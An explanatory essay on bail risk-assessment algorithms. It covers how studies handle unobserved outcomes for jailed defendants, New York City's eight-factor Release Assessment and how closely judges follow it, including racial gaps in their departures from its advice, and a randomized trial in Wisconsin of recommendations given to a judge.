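An agency that builds a bail algorithm has to decide how to handle the missing outcomes, even if it never compares the algorithm with judges. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases to examine how much this decision matters. They use "label indeterminacy" to describe outcomes that don't reveal what a defendant would have done if free. For example, Pennsylvania's records show almost all jailed defendants as having appeared in court, but they had little choice because they were in custody.

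The researchers tried five ways of handling these cases.

| Treatment of jailed defendants | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded appearance | They would all have come to court if released |
| Count them as failures to appear | They would all have missed court |
| Leave them out | Judges in effect chose them at random |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data contain everything that affected the judge's decision, and everyone had some chance of release |
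| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | People who look similar in the data behave similarly |

For each treatment, they trained a logistic regression and two kinds of model built from decision trees. Changing the treatment altered the predictions more than changing the type of model did, except that reweighting gave almost the same predictions as leaving jailed defendants out.

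Steging and Zbiegień do not say which treatment is best, and they couldn't tell from their data, because the outcomes needed to decide don't exist. None of the five treatments uses differences in leniency between judges, which Kleinberg and colleagues used to check their estimates. But the result is useful to an official buying an algorithm, because vendors like to talk about the type of model, when how they handled people in jail may matter more. An official could ask for results under the first two treatments in the table, which Steging and Zbiegień suggest might serve as lower and upper bounds. If a defendant's score changes greatly between the two, it depends heavily on a guess about the missing outcomes.

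Counting every jailed defendant as a failure is dangerous because the algorithm learns to recommend jail for the kinds of people judges used to jail, and if judges follow it, their decisions become the training data for the next version. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the experts' decision as the outcome only where experts almost always agree. This helps with groups whose members are never released, such as defendants whose charges make them ineligible for bail, because reweighting can't create evidence about them. The approach works only if the experts agree because they are right, and they may instead share a bias.

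### A "free lunch"?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan make the largest claim based on the bail simulation. They calculate the marginal value of public funds, which is a policy's benefit to people divided by its net cost to the government. When a policy saves the government more than it costs, they treat the ratio as infinite and call the policy a "free lunch".

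For bail, they started with the simulated cut in detention of about 40% and assumed that judges using the algorithm would achieve a quarter of it. With 20,000 cases a year and half of the defendants in jail, that means 1,000 fewer detentions. They valued the benefit to each defendant at $3,200 and the saving to the city at $34,500. The saving comes from an average stay of 115 days at $1,500 a day, of which they assumed the city would actually save only 20%, since a jail with fewer inmates still needs most of its staff. They put the cost of the algorithm at $4 million. Leaving aside any benefit to the wider public, the ratio is

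$3.2 million / ($4 million − $34.5 million)

The denominator is negative, so the ratio counts as infinite. But the number of detentions avoided comes from applying an assumption to a simulation, and the claim that failures to appear would not rise also comes from the simulation. Only one of the paper's four examples, an algorithm that places college students in courses, uses benefits measured in a randomized trial. That algorithm saved the government about $230 per student and cost $140.

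The bail calculation leaves a lot of room for error. At $34,500 each, avoiding about 116 detentions a year would cover the $4 million, so the judges would need to achieve only about 3% of the simulated reduction. But if they ignored the algorithm entirely, the city would save nothing. Ludwig and colleagues accept that this could happen, and no analysis of old cases can rule it out.

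## People in the decision: from the study to New York's courtrooms

The bail study's simulated gains assume that judges always follow the algorithm, though Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use it only as a decision aid. They say only pilots in real courtrooms can reveal the actual effect.

They simulated two kinds of aid. The simpler one is a warning before a high-risk release, like the lane-departure alert in some cars. Someone has to decide how much risk should trigger it. If the warning appeared whenever a defendant's chance of missing court exceeded 39.7%, and judges always obeyed, the jailing rate would rise by 2.9 percentage points and failures to appear would fall by 11.8%. With a threshold of 30.7%, jailing would rise by 6.7 points and failures to appear would fall by 23.4%. Warnings can only increase the number of people jailed, so they can't help a city that wants to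 jail fewer.

The other aid ranks every defendant by risk and recommends jail or release for each. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to an autopilot because the judge can override it at any time. The main simulation uses this policy, which, unlike a warning, can lower the jailing rate.

Judges who override the algorithm could make the results better or worse than the simulated ones. A judge may notice something important that isn't in the records, or may reject a good forecast because of a misleading impression. To see which is more likely, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the records, without data on who missed court. They then took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing those whom the second algorithm predicted judges would be most likely to jail.

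This imitation of the judges did better than the judges. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and the imitation could match them by jailing only 4.7 points more. Imitations of individual judges also did better than the judges they were based on. When judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps because of their mood or a defendant's demeanor, they therefore tend to make worse decisions. This suggests that many overrides of a forecast would be mistakes, although a judge who has seen the forecast may depart from it more carefully.

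### From the study to a new tool

Practitioners soon heard about the problem of compliance through Oglesby-Neal's 2017 digest for the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, an information service funded by the US Justice Department. Oglesby-Neal described both designs, pointed out that even a perfect model would achieve nothing if judges were unwilling to use it, and advised officials to consult judges and run pilots before introducing a tool widely.

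New York City was already working on its own tool. According to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, a news article on the city's criminal justice website, the effort began in 2014, when a new mayor wanted to shrink the jail population. In 2017 the city's Criminal Justice Agency hired Luminosity, a pretrial research company, and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, under Ludwig, to update its Release Assessment. Kleinberg sat on the project's advisory council, though membership did not imply endorsement of the result.

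The University of Chicago Crime Lab says in *The First Ten*, a history of its first decade, that the bail study "helped inspire" this partnership. It credits the study, not the magazine article. The city's effort started before either appeared, so the study probably influenced the choice of partners and methods more than the decision to act.

The existing assessment dated from 2003, and judges do not seem to have relied on it much. In 2014 it recommended release on recognizance (release without bail or supervision) for only 34.8% of defendants, while judges released 65.4% that way.

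### Eight factors and a score

In *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York explain how they built the replacement. They began with about a million cases from 2009 to 2015 that had continued past arraignment, the first court hearing. The two teams worked separately at first, testing about 2,000 ways to measure defendants' convictions, missed court dates, pending cases and community ties. They then compared their results and agreed on eight factors.

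The New York teams used logistic regression because they considered methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, too opaque. Oglesby-Neal's digest had called machine learning transparent because researchers must list the factors that go into a model. Beyond such a list, the teams wanted a defense lawyer to be able to check the score, challenge it and have it corrected during the hearing.

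Each defendant starts with 25 points and loses some for each factor that applies. A bench warrant is a judge's order to arrest someone, usually for missing court.

| Factor | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Time since last bench warrant | 6 if under a year, 4 if one to two years, 3 if two to five years |
| Two or more bench warrants in the last five years | 2 |
| Any conviction in the last year | 2 |
| Misdemeanor convictions in the last three years | 1 for one, 2 for two, 3 for three or more |
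| Any felony conviction in the last ten years | 1 |
| Any pending case | 3 |
| Time at last two addresses | 2 if under three years, 5 if no address |
| No phone number | 3 |

The points are the regression's coefficients, rescaled and rounded to whole numbers. Take an invented defendant with a bench warrant from 18 months ago, a pending case and two years at the last two addresses. The score is

25 − 4 − 3 − 2 = 16

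and anyone in the courtroom can check it.

On cases from 2014, the new score's AUC ("area under the curve"), a measure of ranking accuracy, was 0.677. The old assessment's AUC was 0.670, so the new one ranks defendants only slightly better. On the same measure, the bail study's algorithm reached about 0.71, and guessing would get 0.5.

The teams also redesigned the form. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioral design firm that worked on the project, judges and lawyers used to receive the assessment as a sheet of paper in their case packets. In interviews, some court staff said they didn't know what a score or "moderate risk" meant. The new form therefore shows how many out of 100 people with the same score come to all their court dates. The designers chose this format because research suggests people reason better about such counts than about percentages.

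### Where to draw the line

The recommendations changed most. The new tool would have recommended release on recognizance for 88.4% of defendants in 2014, compared with 34.8% under the old one. The two tools rank people about equally well, so most of this difference comes from where the builders set the cut-offs.

The builders wanted to recommend release for as many people as possible without increasing missed court dates. In a sample of 70,597 cases from 2014, 7,510 defendants had missed court. They estimated how many people at each score would miss court if released, using imputation for those in jail. They then looked for a cut-off at which the number expected to miss court among those recommended for release was about the same as the actual number.

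A single cut-off could have kept the total the same, but it would have changed who missed court. The number who missed court would have fallen by 6% among defendants charged with misdemeanors and risen by 22% for nonviolent felonies and 41% for violent felonies. Judges had been releasing far fewer people in felony cases, so a single cut-off would have freed many more of them.

The builders therefore matched the numbers separately for each type of charge. The tool recommends release on recognizance for scores of at least 12 for misdemeanors, 16 for nonviolent felonies and 19 for violent felonies. It recommends against release on recognizance for anyone who scores below 12. For felony defendants who score between 12 and the threshold for their charge, its advice is "consider all options". The invented defendant with 16 points would get a recommendation for release on a nonviolent felony charge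 but not on a violent one.

This sets the highest bar for the people who seem least likely to miss court. Among defendants released in 2014, 9.7% of those charged with violent felonies missed court, compared with 13.7% of those charged with misdemeanors. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, cite research that finds the same pattern after accounting for other differences. They say the cut-offs are based on the assumption that judges will want more assurance before releasing someone accused of violence. The forecast covers only court attendance, but the recommendation also reflects a view about which missed court dates matter most.

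The builders' claim that missed court dates would not increase also has a weakness. Their projection counts only people the tool recommends for release on recognizance. Judges release some of the others on bail or under supervision, and some of those people will miss court too. The total could therefore rise even if judges followed every recommendation.

### Checking the tool again

The Release Assessment was in use citywide by the end of 2019. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025), in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, tested it again on cases from 2022 and 2023. Goh and colleagues report that its AUC had risen to 0.796. Of the released defendants whom the tool had recommended for release on recognizance, 90% came to every court date.

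The scoring had not changed, so the higher AUC must come from changes in the defendants, the courts or the data. The same tool can have quite different accuracy figures in different cities or years, so officials should be careful when comparing them.

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment*, updated in March 2026, gives newer appearance rates for each score. Of 100 people with a perfect score, 96 come to every court date, up from an original estimate of 93. Of 100 people with scores of 9 to 11, 48 do, down from 63. The gap between high and low scores now looks much wider, although the two sets of rates aren't strictly comparable because the original estimates included imputed outcomes for people in jail.

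Selective labels affect the 90% figure too, because it covers only people judges released. Supervision or bail may also have encouraged some of them to return. The figure is good evidence that the tool identifies people who usually come to court, but weaker evidence that everyone it recommends would do as well without conditions.

### What judges did

Goh and colleagues compared the tool's advice with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of cases, and judges granted it in 63%. The table shows how often the judges' decisions matched the advice.

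| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges agreed when it did | Judges agreed when it advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges agreed much more often with advice against release on recognizance than with advice for it. When the tool recommended release on recognizance for someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of cases and chose supervised release in another 29%.

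Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges looked at the tool. A judge who ignored it but released most people charged with misdemeanors would still agree with it most of the time. Older figures suggest that this may explain much of the agreement. In 2014, judges released 77.3% of misdemeanor defendants on recognizance, though the old assessment recommended it for only 36.3%. From 2021 to 2023, they released 78%, with a tool that recommended it for 92%. For violent felonies, the share of defendants released on recognizance fell from 33.9% to 25%, even though the share the tool recommended for it about doubled. These figures show no sign of a large shift toward the tool's advice, but they can't isolate its effect because New York also changed its bail law in this period.

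Judges' responses to the tool also varied by borough. When it recommended release on recognizance for a nonviolent felony, judges in the Bronx granted it 72% of the time, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Local prosecutors may explain some of the difference, because their bail requests also influence judges.

Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already includes. That may be partly right, but judges could also be using the same information with a stricter cut-off. In violent felony cases with a recommendation for release on recognizance, judges granted it to 39% of people with a perfect score and 17% of those with scores of 19 to 22, who are more likely to miss court.

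A stricter view of attendance doesn't explain why judges denied release on recognizance to most people with perfect scores. The type of charge seems to matter more. Among violent felony defendants with the same recommendation, judges released on recognizance 48% of those accused of assault but only 11% of those facing firearm or other weapons charges. Yet Goh and colleagues cite research showing that people with felony weapons charges are more likely than others to come to court, other things being equal. Judges may be worried about danger, which New York law does not allow as a reason for setting bail. But the law is not entirely clear, because it also tells judges to consider, among other factors, any history of using or possessing guns.

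If so, a more accurate forecast of court attendance won't change many of these decisions, because the judges are pursuing a goal that the tool leaves out. An official who wants judges to follow the tool would first have to decide whether that goal is legitimate.

Judges' departures from the advice also created racial gaps that the advice did not contain. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. When the tool recommended release, judges granted it to 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. They set bail for 44% of Black, 39% of Hispanic and 29% of white defendants.

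After Goh and colleagues accounted for differences in charges, criminal history, housing and other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. They note that the remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean overt bias. Their data also grouped some quite different charges together, which could account for part of it. Whatever the cause, a city can't ensure equal treatment just by adjusting an algorithm's recommendations, as the bail study's simulation did, if judges follow those recommendations more often for one group than another.

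### Does advice improve decisions?

To learn whether a tool improves decisions, researchers need to compare similar cases with and without its advice, because even perfect agreement with the tool would not show improvement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen bail hearings but not in the others. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The recommendation was either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets a defendant go without depositing money.

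The researchers counted two kinds of mistake, which for missed court dates are giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court and requiring cash bail from someone who would have come anyway. The second kind is impossible to observe directly, because of selective labels. But its frequency can be written as

P(cash bail and would have come) = P(would have come) − P(signature bond and came)

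where "would have come" means with a signature bond. Because chance decided which cases had a recommendation, P(would have come) should be the same in both groups. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, and everything left is on record. They can't tell how often the judge was wrong, but they can estimate whether the recommendations changed that.

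The recommendations had some influence. The judge's decisions matched them in 69.9% of the 943 cases when the judge didn't see them and 75.5% of the 948 cases when the judge did. But the error rate did not improve significantly, and the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without them. These were interim results, and a trial of this size could miss a small benefit.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool automatically would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, because it would have required cash bail from too many people who posed no problem. A large language model they tested also did worse than the judge. These results don't necessarily contradict the bail study, which compared the algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. In Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, well above the judge's rate,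 so its worse results may be due to a harsh cut-off as much as a poor ranking.

In New York, by contrast, the tool is more lenient than the judges. Goh and colleagues want the city to train judges in how the tool works and keep them informed about its results. If judges agreed with the tool more often, fewer people would probably be in jail or under supervision, but the Wisconsin trial shows that decisions would not necessarily be more accurate. The city could test this by offering the training to a randomly chosen half of its judges first, then comparing detention and missed court dates between the two halves.
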